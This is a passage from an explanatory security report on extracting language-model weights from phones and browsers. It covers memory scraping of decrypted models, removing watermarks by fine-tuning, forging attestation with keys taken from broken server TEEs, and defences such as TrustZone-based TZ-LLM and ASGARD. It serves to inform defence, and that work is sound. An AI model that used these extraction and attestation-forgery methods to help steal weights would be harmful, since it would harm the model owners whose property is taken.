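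Holding the weights gives a thief more direct ways to remove a watermark. If the provider's software adds the watermark while the model is generating text, the thief can run the same weights in software that doesn't. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes the same point about safeguards that developers release alongside a model, which anyone with access to the model can easily switch off. A mark inside the weights is harder to remove because the thief may not know where it is. But the thief can fine-tune or compress the model, or merge it with others, and, given a way to detect the mark, check after each attempt whether it has gone. An API customer can't alter the provider's weights, so this part of the threat is new. How well such marks survive tampering has to be tested by experiment, and the *International AI Safety Report* still lists making them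 more resistant as an open problem.

### Three kinds of adversary

So far the thief has had a readable copy. Whether a user can get one depends on how the app protects the model and on where the user attacks. Huang and colleagues distinguish three adversaries:

- An input-level adversary controls what goes into the model, such as a photo or a prompt, but leaves the model and the device alone. Their aim is usually to make the model give a wrong answer.
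- A model-level adversary gets at the stored model file, to copy it or to change it.
- An execution-level adversary watches or interferes with the model as it runs. They might read decrypted weights from memory, or infer the architecture from the power that the chip draws.

The survey rates the input-level adversary as the least practical, because a phone's owner normally controls what goes into it. Attacking another person's phone while it runs a model is also hard. A thief who wants the weights needs neither attack, because they can install the app on their own phone, where they have the passcode, can run any analysis tools they like and can start again after every mistake. If every customer gets the same file, a copy from the thief's phone is as good as one from anybody else's. The only victim who could notice the theft is the company that owns the model.

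*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary attack by such a thief, Alice, on a medical app that its developer, Bob, defends.

1. Alice unpacks the app to look for the model file, but Bob has encrypted it.
2. She runs the app and searches the phone's memory for the decrypted model. Bob has moved the model into a trusted execution environment, which she can't read.
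3. She monitors the traffic between the protected and unprotected parts of the phone. Bob has shuffled it so that the patterns tell her nothing.
4. She queries the model and trains a student on the answers, and Bob makes the answers misleading.

An API customer can use only the last of these routes. Alice also risks much less, because no provider can see her failures and close her account.

### Within reach but not always recoverable

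Huang and colleagues caution that someone who has a model on their own phone may still be unable to reconstruct it. Developers may use their own encryption or an unusual software framework, and a thief then has to identify the model, decrypt it and work out its format. Even a readable file may need converting before the thief can fine-tune it, because mobile formats typically support only inference. Researchers have built conversion tools such as REOM, but most of the work the survey covers concerns image recognition, and there is less evidence about language models.

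The thief may not need to recover everything, though, since a surrogate only has to perform about as well as the original. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, assume that the device's owner will identify the public checkpoint the model came from and use it as a starting point. Identifying it can be easy even without the weights. *From Models to Services* describes a tool, LLMmap, that distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight queries. CoreGuard's results suggest that a thief who has the checkpoint and most of the model's layers can recover much of the original's performance.

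White-box access has uses besides theft. An adversary with the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use them to design inputs that fool the model (adversarial inputs). According to Nayan and colleagues, having the weights also makes it easier to test whether a particular person's data was in the training set. A 2026 review of 71 papers, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, found that about a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial inputs, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defence papers were about protecting intellectual property.

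### Why a provider cannot take the weights back

When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it warned that it would not be able to add safeguards or revoke access if attackers modified them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, websites that host models can take copies down, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can keep it or upload it elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot guarantee that people will install it.

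A company that ships a model inside an app can stop the app from running old versions of the model, but a thief has no reason to keep using the app.

If researchers find a flaw in the encryption or scrambling of one version, the company can protect the next version better, but not the files that users have already saved. A thief can store a model that nobody yet knows how to unlock and wait for someone to publish a method.

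A stolen model loses value while the thief waits to unlock it, because models become outdated quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and on-device models start well below that level. A thief who needs two years to unlock one may find a better model for free. The owner of a specialised model trained on private data can rely much less on it becoming outdated, since nobody may ever publish an equivalent.

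## How well are the models already on phones and in browsers protected?

Many apps store their models unencrypted, so copying one takes little more than unpacking the app. Other apps encrypt their models but have to decrypt the weights before using them, and researchers have often found the decrypted copy in the phone's memory. Most measurements come from Android and cover small models that recognise faces, documents or objects. There is much less evidence about the language models that Apple and Google now install.

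### The first large survey

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) examined 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468 of them.

To tell whether a model file was encrypted, they measured its entropy. A file is a series of bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy is

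H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

A file that repeats a single byte value scores 0, and one in which all 256 values are equally common scores 8, the maximum. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models score almost exactly 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. After ruling out compressed files, which can also score highly, the researchers used 7.99 as the threshold for encryption.

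By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) had no encryption. Only 26% of the apps with models on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. Many of the Chinese apps used models from specialist vendors such as SenseTime, and encryption was much more common among SenseTime's customers than among users of Google's TensorFlow. Some developers obscure the text that describes a model's layers instead of encrypting the file. Sun and colleagues didn't count this as protection, because a thief can run a model without understanding it.

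The researchers then installed 82 apps that seemed to use encryption and searched their own phones' memory for decrypted models. They got the relevant feature to work in only 29 of the apps, and recovered models from 18 of those, or 62% (the paper gives 66%). Some of the other apps required a local phone number or bank account, which a thief in the right country might well have. The search tool was also deliberately simple, so its results are closer to a minimum than to a measure of what a skilled thief could do.

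Of the 15 models the paper describes individually, 12 were still intact in memory after the app had finished using them. Extra layers of encryption made no difference. One loan app encrypted each model and then encrypted the bundle of encrypted files, but it had to decrypt both layers before it could run a model.

Because vendors sell the same model to many customers, the 18 successes exposed models in 347 apps. The most widely shared encrypted model was in 81 apps. If a vendor gives all its customers the same file, a thief can choose whichever app is easiest to attack.

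The vendors' licences were also poorly protected. Their software checked for a valid licence before decrypting a model, but app developers usually left the licence in the app package, where anyone could copy it. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one in which 12 companies shared a licence. They couldn't tell which cases were illegal, but companies had a clear motive to copy licences, since the vendor Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for one that worked offline on any number of devices.

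The researchers contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. One hadn't known that its models could leak, and two said they had no practical way to protect their models. A company that already used encryption began working on stronger protection.

### Later measurements

Two later studies repeated parts of this work. Nayan and colleagues gathered about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on watermarking models in finished apps, searched Google Play for models in Google's TFLite format.

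| Study | Apps searched | Models stored unencrypted | Encrypted models recovered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 4,254 of 6,522 (65%) | From 18 of 29 apps |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 210,000 | 49% of 16,500 | 0 of 10 |
| *THEMIS* | 63,121 | 1,345 of 1,366 (98%) | 19 of 21 |

(The first paper prints 77% for its share of unencrypted models, but its own counts give 65%.)

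The three studies searched different stores for different file formats, so the table can't show whether protection has improved. Within their own collection, Nayan and colleagues saw the unencrypted share rise between 2020 and 2023. Counting each distinct model only once lowered the share from 49% to 34%, because apps reuse unencrypted models more than encrypted ones. Some of the unencrypted models are probably free public ones, which nobody has a reason to encrypt. The totals don't separate these from models that a company paid to develop, so they overstate how much valuable property is unprotected.

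The results in the last column differ mostly because the studies used different tools. Nayan and colleagues used the one that Sun's team had written several years earlier. Some apps blocked it or, again, asked for phone numbers and bank accounts. The tool also had trouble identifying where a model began and ended in memory. *THEMIS* found that the same method recovered only 7 of its 21 encrypted models. It raised this to 19 by also tracking how each app used its model and filling in missing information about the model's inputs and outputs. Encryption therefore defeated the old general-purpose tool much more often than the improved version, although 21 models is a small sample.

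Nayan and colleagues had similar trouble with an attack that infers a model's architecture from its memory traffic. It worked on the models in the original paper but failed on those from real apps. Published attacks can therefore make theft look easier than it is, at least for someone who wants to steal a model just by running a ready-made tool.

A thief may also be able to reuse an app's model by copying the app's own code for running it. This helps because someone with a stolen file may not know what inputs the model takes or what its outputs mean, as Nayan and colleagues point out. *DEMISTIFY*, a paper by Ren and colleagues, describes a tool that finds the app's code, extracts it along with the model and generates a script to run them. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, the tool succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 leading apps (83%).

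Most of the models in these studies are much smaller than typical language models. The largest recovered model that Sun and colleagues listed was 20 MB, and most of those in *THEMIS* were under 30 MB, whereas the Gemini Nano file in Chrome is about 4 GB. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running language models in isolated hardware, assumes that they have the same weakness, but it bases this on an earlier study of mobile apps. The assumption is reasonable, because a language model's weights also have to be readable when the processor uses them.

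### What encryption can't cover

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the secret key can unscramble it. The usual method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values, which is too many to guess. A thief who copies an encrypted model from an app package or a phone's storage can't use it without the key.

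The phone can't use that file either, because multiplying by encrypted weights would give a meaningless answer. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Nayan and colleagues consider it far too slow for real apps. So an app obtains the key, decrypts the model and keeps the readable weights in memory. A language model needs its weights for every token, so they probably stay there while the user is using the feature.

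A thief can therefore target either the key or the decrypted weights, both of which are on a device the thief owns. Ordinary security software doesn't help because it is designed to protect a device's owner from other people. Some newer designs keep the weights in hardware that the owner can't read.

Encryption is still worth having. Nayan and colleagues call it highly effective against large-scale theft, because a program can unpack thousands of apps automatically, but recovering an encrypted model from memory requires running each app and triggering the feature that uses the model. This protects ordinary models well, but it does less for a very valuable one, since a thief may be willing to spend weeks on a single app.

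Many developers leave their models unencrypted. Nayan and colleagues suspect this is because most of the available tools work only with one vendor's products or one type of model file. Speed isn't the reason, since they decrypted a 1 MB file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

### How Apple encrypts models in apps

Apple introduced encryption for Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps, in the 2020 developer session *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*. The process has four steps.

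1. The developer creates a key in Xcode, Apple's programming software, and Apple stores it on its servers.
2. Xcode encrypts the model while building the app, as Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* explains. From then on, the copy in the app package is unreadable.
3. When the app loads the model, the device fetches the key from Apple and stores it locally, according to an answer on Apple's developer forum, *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access*. Loading can fail if the device can't reach Apple's server to get the key.
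4. The device decrypts the model and holds the readable version in memory, according to Packt's *Encrypting Core ML models*, part of a programming book.

The model is therefore readable on the developer's computer before step 2 and in the memory of the user's device after step 4. Samsung's Knox encrypts models for Android apps in a similar way and has the same gap, according to Nayan and colleagues.

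In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, security consultant Pastuszak (2026) tested Core ML's model encryption and found that it uses AES with a 128-bit key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the key and the decryption, and Apple has made FairPlay's code very hard to follow. Pastuszak could not extract the key or decrypt the file. But by taking control of an app while it was running, Pastuszak could send the model any input and read its prediction, which "allows us to use other people's encrypted CoreML models".

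In this test, Apple's encryption kept the weights secret but didn't stop unauthorised use of the model. The attacker had only black-box access but could make unmetered queries. Pastuszak does not report trying to copy the decrypted weights from memory, so the test doesn't show whether they are safe there. The large Android studies don't answer this question either, because iPhones restrict access to memory differently.

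Developers also have to opt in to encryption. If they don't, a user can extract the model from the app package and, after some reverse engineering, run it in another app on Apple hardware.

Core ML encryption is a service for other companies' models, and Apple may protect its own language model differently. Simon, who traced that model on a MacBook, did not open the file to check.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

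Google has put a language model on far more computers than any app in these surveys could reach. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) calls Chrome the widest deployment of Gemini Nano and says the Google products in its title together reach hundreds of millions of devices.

Chrome downloads the model when a website or browser feature first needs it. According to Google's *The Prompt API*, the computer must have at least 22 GB of free disk space and either a graphics processor with more than 4 GB of memory or a reasonably powerful main processor with 16 GB of memory. Anyone with such a computer can get the file by installing Chrome, which is free. Google's guide to how Chrome manages the model covers downloads, updates and deletion, but does not mention encryption.

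Users publicly posted copies of Gemini Nano's weights in 2024, the year Google began offering the model in Chrome. Google has released new versions regularly since then, so those copies are out of date. Each update replaces the whole file because the weights can change a lot between versions.

The file attracted much wider attention in May 2026, when posts on social media warned that Chrome was silently filling people's disks. Some users feared that the file was spyware. Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026) explained that it was a language model and that running it locally was better for privacy. But the article agreed that users had reason to be annoyed, because Chrome had downloaded the file without asking or telling them.

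In Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google replied that the model powers features such as scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud. Chrome removes it automatically if the computer runs low on resources. Google also said that in February it started giving users a setting to turn off and delete the model, although the reporter couldn't find this setting on a Mac. Google's statement covered disk space and privacy, but not people copying the model.

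The copied file may also be easier to use than most models taken from apps, because Google has open-sourced LiteRT-LM, the software that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome. LiteRT-LM also runs Google's openly released Gemma models.

### Giving the model away

A provider can avoid some of these problems by publishing its model. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under an Apache licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including in commercial products. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes the Gemma 4 models as the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano on Android.

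A thief who extracted Gemini Nano 4 from a phone would therefore gain only Google's changes to Gemma 4. Chou and Chang mention extra performance optimisations, but don't say how much the weights differ. If Google did a lot of further training, those changes could still be valuable.

The relationship is less clear in Chrome, because the April announcement is about Android. The example sizes in Google's guide for Chrome, 2 and 4 billion parameters, match the names of Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, but the guide doesn't say that Chrome's file comes from them. The copies that users posted in 2024 can't be copies of Gemma 4, which didn't exist yet.

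Some of the difference between a public model and a product can sit in a separate, much smaller file. Chrome's proofreading feature, for example, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights alone and adds a correction to them. If W is a table of weights with h rows and h columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has h rows and r columns, A has r rows and h columns, and r is much smaller than h. With h = 2,048 and r = 16, W has about 4.2 million weights, while A and B together have 65,536, or 1.6% as many. A company could publish W and try to keep only A and B secret. It would have much less to protect, but a thief would also have much less to copy.

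Google presents the release of Gemma 4 as a benefit to developers, not as a response to theft. On the Android Developers Blog, it encourages them to start building with the open model to prepare for phones with Gemini Nano 4. The release does Google little harm, partly because it keeps its most capable models on its own servers. It gives up exclusive use of a small model and gets more apps for Android in return.

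The same choice would make little sense for a company whose main product is the model on the customer's device. If a medical software firm trained a model on private patient records, publishing the weights would give competitors the result of its work. The firm could build on Gemma 4 without publishing its changes, but those changes would still be on every customer's phone.

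## Can secure hardware hide the weights from the owner of the device?

Secure hardware can hide a model's weights from any software the owner runs, and recent prototypes do this without slowing a small language model much. The hardware gives far less protection against an owner who opens the machine. In 2025, researchers broke the leading server versions of this hardware with equipment costing under $1,000, and Intel replied that its technology was never meant to stop such attacks.

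### What a trusted execution environment isolates

An app that encrypts its model still has to decrypt the weights into ordinary memory, where the phone's owner can look for them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can instead hold the weights where the main operating system cannot access them.

Most phones have a TEE called TrustZone, a feature of Arm-designed processors. *TZ-LLM*, a proposal for running language models inside TrustZone, describes how the hardware works. TrustZone divides the machine into a normal world, which runs the user's apps and an operating system such as Android, and a secure world with its own small operating system. A memory controller can mark up to eight continuous regions of memory as secure and block the normal world from reading them. Some components, such as the neural processor (NPU), can read memory without going through the main processor, so the controller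 checks their requests too.

The model file stays encrypted in the phone's ordinary storage. Its key is stored there too, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects. Only the secure operating system can decrypt the model's key, and it passes that key only to the program that runs the model.

This arrangement can hide the weights from a malicious app or an owner who has taken full control of Android. The provider still has to trust the companies that made the chip and wrote the secure operating system, because a mistake in either could expose the weights.

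### How a provider checks before it sends the key

A provider that sends a decryption key over the internet needs to know that a real TEE will receive it, and not a program that imitates one. Remote attestation is the standard way to check. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a document from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, use a proprietary machine-learning model as one of their examples. A typical exchange goes like this:

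1. When the device starts, code in its read-only memory measures the next program to run. The measurement is usually a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. That program then measures the one after it, and so on.
2. The device signs the measurements with a secret key that only genuine hardware should have, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the software it has approved.
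4. If everything matches, the provider sends the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device.

*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a second design for protecting models on phones, adds two conditions for starting the protected environment. The provider must have signed the environment's software, and the phone must still be locked to the manufacturer's system. The environment downloads the model once, encrypts it with a key specific to that environment, and stores it on the phone for later use.

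Storing the model on a phone lets the phone's owner use it offline. But if researchers later find a flaw in that type of phone, refusing further downloads won't protect the copies already stored.

The procedure also depends on the signing key in step 2 staying secret. Anyone who extracts that key from one device can sign a false report, and the provider can't tell that the device isn't running the software listed in the report.

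### An adversary who owns the machine

TEEs usually protect a user's secrets from other parties. On a phone, they guard secrets such as encryption keys from malware, which the owner also wants to keep out. In a data centre, they protect a customer's data from the company that runs the servers. That company has physical access to the machines, but it risks losing its business if customers catch it spying on them.

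A provider that hides a model in a TEE is protecting it from the person who bought the device. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may be the customer, and Moon and colleagues name "malicious device owners" as the problem in their conference slides. Such an owner can replace the operating system and attach equipment to the circuit board.

### Why whole models have run slowly in TEEs

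The simplest design puts the entire model in the TEE. This design is considered slow partly because of figures like the one in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection* (2021), which puts throughput more than 50 times lower in a TEE than on a graphics processor (GPU). That figure compares a main processor inside a TEE with a GPU outside one, so much of the gap comes from not using the GPU and would remain even if isolation caused no slowdown.

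Secure memory has also been very small. *ShadowNet* (2020) found only 14 MB available to secure programs on a test board, while AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, takes up 242 MB. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (2021) used Intel's SGX, a TEE for PCs and servers, to run a model that needed over 1 GB with between 28 and 168 MB of secure memory. SGX did this by encrypting parts of the model, moving them to ordinary memory and fetching them back when needed, but this copying takes time. In the tests for *Amulet* (2025), a transformer model didn't fit in the device's TEE at all.

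Newer servers have largely solved both problems. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters entirely inside TEEs on Intel server processors. Throughput was less than 10% lower and delays were less than 20% longer than on the same processors without the protection. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU with its own secure mode, throughput fell by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured larger losses, of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, but these are still far smaller than a factor of 50.

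Phones' secure hardware is not yet suited to running language models. Manufacturers usually reserve a small, fixed amount of secure memory when the phone starts, typically 10 to 32 MB according to Moon and colleagues, and leave the NPU in the normal world so that ordinary apps can use it. *FlexServe* (2026), another proposal for running language models in TrustZone, reports a test in which the calculations took 30.06 seconds on the main processor in the secure world and 1.94 seconds on the NPU outside it. Many researchers have therefore put only part of the work in the TEE, while others have tried to bring the memory and the NPU inside it.

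### TZ-LLM: the whole model in the secure world

*TZ-LLM* describes its system as the first attempt to use TrustZone to keep on-device language models secret. The system runs on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer board with 16 GB of memory and a mobile-type processor that includes an NPU.

They first timed a plain version that claims secure memory when a request arrives and gives it back afterwards. Before it could start on a prompt, an 8-bit copy of Llama-3-8B needed 11.6 seconds:

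| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Start the software and load the vocabulary | 2.31 |
| Clear a continuous 8 GB block of memory | 4.18 |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypt them | 0.89 |
| Set aside working memory | 0.17 |

Clearing the memory takes so long because TrustZone can protect only contiguous blocks, so the system has to move other apps' data first. Keeping the weights in secure memory permanently would avoid most of the delay, but it would leave 8 GB less for everything else on the phone.

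After this cold start, the plain version took another 164.6 seconds to process a 512-token prompt because it could not use the NPU. The NPU does this 12.5 times faster, in roughly 13 seconds. For a long prompt, the missing NPU therefore added much more delay than the cold start.

#### Restoring the weights while the model runs

A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the software can prepare weights before it needs them. *TZ-LLM* starts calculating as soon as the first layer is ready, while it clears memory for the later layers, reads their weights and decrypts them. The software's start-up state is already saved on the device, which removes most of the time in the table's first row.

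The main processor, the NPU and the storage can all work at the same time, but each can do only so much at once. Even with a perfect schedule, the time to the first token, T, can't be shorter than the busiest of them allows:

T ≥ max(L, A + D + C, C + N)

Here L is the time to read from storage, A is the time to clear memory, D is the time to decrypt, C is the time for calculations that must run on the main processor, and N is the time for calculations on the NPU. A, D and C add up because those tasks share the main processor. C and N add up because each step of the model needs the result of the one before. In tests with a fifth of the weights already in memory, *TZ-LLM* came within about 10% of this limit.

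With a 512-token prompt, most of the 9.1 seconds spent on clearing, reading and decrypting can overlap with the calculation. A short prompt requires too little calculation for this, so the system keeps the first layers in secure memory after each answer, for as long as other apps don't need the space. It releases the last layers first, which also keeps the secure memory in one continuous block.

#### Sharing the neural processor

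The board's ordinary NPU driver, the software that operates the NPU, has about 60,000 lines of code, including the parts of Linux it depends on. Moving all that code into the secure world would also move its bugs there, and switching between two full drivers would take 32 milliseconds each time.

*TZ-LLM* instead leaves scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver and adds a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that runs only the model's jobs.

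1. The secure driver prepares a job in secure memory and places an empty stand-in for it in the ordinary driver's queue.
2. When the stand-in reaches the front, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls and waits for any earlier job to finish. Only then does it let the NPU read secure memory. In any other order, a job that the owner had started earlier might copy the weights out.
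4. The secure driver checks that the job is the next one due, so that a modified operating system can't repeat jobs or change their order. It then runs the job and returns the NPU.

#### What it costs

On three sets of realistic prompts, *TZ-LLM* produced the first token roughly 4 to 11 times faster than the plain version, cutting the wait by 76.1% to 90.9%. Much of this speedup came from the NPU. After the first token, it generated text only 0.9% to 23.2% faster, because the model then produces one token at a time, which leaves much of the NPU idle.

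The comparison with an unprotected model matters more to someone deciding whether to use the system. When the unprotected model also had to load its weights from storage, *TZ-LLM* took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. When the unprotected model was already in memory, the researchers put the overhead at 2.5 to 3.7 times for short chat messages and 8.1% to 21.2% for the two sets with longer prompts. They consider a permanently loaded model impractical on a phone because it takes up too much memory, though people who use an assistant all day might disagree.

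The design also suits some models better than others. Apple's larger on-device model saves memory by loading only the experts that a prompt needs, but *TZ-LLM* would load all of them.

Only a phone's manufacturer could easily adopt this system, because it changes both the secure operating system and the ordinary one. The changes are small, about 110 and 360 lines of code, but a company that only makes apps can't install them on its customers' phones.

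### ASGARD: a virtual machine instead of TrustZone

Moon and colleagues avoid most of TrustZone's limits with a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system and divides one computer into several virtual machines. They extended pKVM, a small hypervisor in the version of Linux that Android 13 uses. The model runs in its own virtual machine, and the hypervisor stops Android from reading that machine's memory.

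The hypervisor also gives this virtual machine direct control of the NPU, and resets the NPU before anything else can use it so that no weights remain inside. The virtual machine runs a cut-down copy of Linux, so the chip maker's NPU software works without changes, whereas it would need adapting or rewriting to run in TrustZone's secure world. The complete software image for the virtual machine is about 17 MB.

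The speed penalty comes mostly from interruptions. NPUs can't perform every operation a model needs, and each time one has to go back to the main processor, the virtual machine must exchange signals with Android. ASGARD groups these operations, which in a small text-generating model cut the number of exits to Android from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9% to 3.3%. None of the six models tested ran more than 6.1% slower than without protection, and one ran slightly faster.

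This is a smaller penalty than *TZ-LLM* reports, but ASGARD's tests were much easier. The virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, about half of what the smallest model in the *TZ-LLM* tests needs for its weights alone. The text-generating model handled 16 tokens and performed a single step. ASGARD may well work for larger models too, but its evaluation didn't test whether it can find several gigabytes of memory on a busy phone, a problem that much of the work on *TZ-LLM* went into solving.

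ASGARD's security also depends on more software. On the chips it targets, TrustZone's secure world can read all of the normal world's memory, including the hypervisor's. A serious bug in either the hypervisor or the secure world could therefore expose the weights to the owner.

### Secure GPUs are still in data centres

A laptop or phone with a secure mode like the H100's would make much of this engineering unnecessary. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) noted that TEEs in GPUs needed custom hardware designed for data centres, and consumer devices have made little visible progress since. *TZ-LLM*, presented in April 2026, reports that phones don't yet have hardware for confidential virtual machines, the kind of TEE that modern servers use. Arm has designed a version called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), but Moon and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no real hardware with it was available.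 StrongBox, a research system, creates a GPU TEE from ordinary TrustZone parts, but it needs changes to the most privileged software on the phone.

Intel used to include SGX, a form of secure hardware, in its consumer processors, but has discontinued that version, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026).

For now, GPU TEEs are most useful to model owners who ship their models to business customers with their own servers. A vendor could encrypt a customised model and release the key only after attestation shows that the customer's H100 is in secure mode. But the customer's staff can still open the server's case and get physical access to the hardware.

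### The 2025 attacks on server memory

Most designs for protecting models don't try to defend against physical attacks. *TZ-LLM* excludes them because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, and ASGARD's guarantees cover only software attacks. Both also exclude side-channel attacks, which exploit indirect clues such as timing or power use. These exclusions make the engineering manageable, but they leave out some of the attacks that a device's owner is best placed to carry out.

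Server TEEs encrypt their memory, but three sets of attacks in 2025 showed that this gives little protection against someone with access to the hardware. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory and the rest of the machine.

| Attack | Memory type | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Extracted secrets from Intel's SGX, including attestation keys, by watching encrypted memory traffic |
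| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Reached protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Broke current Intel and AMD TEEs and undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs |

KU Leuven says the hardware for Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham, costs less than 50 euros. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of TEE.fail, reports that a hobbyist could build the setup from second-hand parts for under $1,000. An earlier estimate for similar equipment was $170,000.

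*TEE Anchor* explains that Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness in how the processor encrypts its memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted data is the same both times. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without the key. Intel's discontinued consumer version of SGX resisted this kind of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped this protection because it wanted to support 1 TB of encrypted memory instead of 512 MB.

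*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. A data centre technician might find it hard to get both kernel control and time alone with the machine, but the owner of a server already has both.

The researchers used an extracted key to produce false attestation reports that passed Intel's checks. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and run GPU work without any TEE while appearing to use one. They weren't trying to steal a language model, but these methods would help a thief, because a vendor that relied on such a report would send its model key to unprotected software.

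#### What the manufacturers replied

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) noted that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It considers such physical attacks outside the scope of the protection and doesn't plan to list them in the public vulnerability catalogue. An optional integrity feature on newer server processors gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept its position on physical attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025), and SC Media reported that AMD didn't plan a fix either.

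After the TEE.fail researchers put a bot online that created fake attestations with a genuine key, Intel updated its revocation lists so that anyone checking against the current list would reject them. Revocation only works for keys that Intel knows have been extracted, and a thief who extracts a key to steal a model has good reason to keep it secret.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the encryption in existing processors with a software update. They expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, and *TEE Anchor* reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. The remaining advice is to know who has the machine. Some services now verify that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only specific processors that they know are held by trusted parties. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research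 forum, quotes a recommendation against letting "arbitrary entities" join a network as trusted nodes.

Those measures suit a cloud company that guards its own buildings. A vendor whose model runs on a customer's premises knows who has the machine, but that customer is the person it worries will extract the weights. The vendor could require a third party to house the server, but the customer would then lose some of the privacy and control that local deployment was supposed to provide.

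### How far this carries over to phones

The server attacks don't transfer directly to phones. They use interposers that fit into the slots for a server's memory modules, but a phone's memory is soldered in place, often on top of the processor. Attaching anything to the soldered connections takes more skill and is more likely to destroy the phone.

On the other hand, a phone that relies on TrustZone doesn't encrypt its secure memory. A thief who read that memory would get the weights directly, without having to infer anything from encrypted traffic. *TZ-LLM* gives the example of cold-boot attacks, which recover data left in memory chips, and suggests that future hardware with memory encryption will deal with them. Arm's CCA would encrypt the memory of its protected virtual machines, but the server attacks suggest that how well this works will depend a lot on which form of encryption chip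 makers choose.

An owner may be able to get the weights without tampering with the memory. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) reviews ways to cause errors in a chip at chosen moments, such as disturbing its voltage or clock speed. Researchers have used such errors to extract secret keys from TEEs. Since a short key decrypts the entire model, a thief who obtained it wouldn't have to read out billions of weights one by one.

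Side channels look less dangerous for the weights themselves. *TZ-LLM* lets the operating system see the size of each table of weights and the duration of each NPU job, which may reveal the architecture but not the values of the weights. According to the paper, there was no known public case of anyone using side channels to steal a language model's weights from a device. Moon and colleagues found that most such attacks on other models recover the architecture or help to train an imitation, and that the ones that recover actual weights tend to need physical access. If a model is based on a public checkpoint, its architecture is already public.

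No study in this group shows anyone extracting a language model from a phone's TEE. This is weak evidence of safety, because hardly any language models have been deployed in one. Moon and colleagues observed that app developers had not adopted earlier TEE designs for protecting models, and *TZ-LLM* is still a prototype on a development board.

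## Can a model be split or scrambled so that the user's copy is useless alone?

A model can be split or scrambled so that the user's copy is useless to someone who only copies the file and tries to run it. Several designs leave most of the model on the device's ordinary processors in a form that produces nonsense, and keep the small secret needed to correct the output in a protected place. Stopping a thief who repairs the copy with further training is harder. In their designers' own tests, the best schemes kept such a thief close to the black-box baseline, but some of those tests assume the thief doesn't use a related public model.

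The protected place is usually a trusted execution environment (TEE). Because a phone's TEE is small and slow, these designs run only small computations in it and leave the large multiplications to a faster chip outside, where the phone's owner can observe them.

### Hiding only some layers

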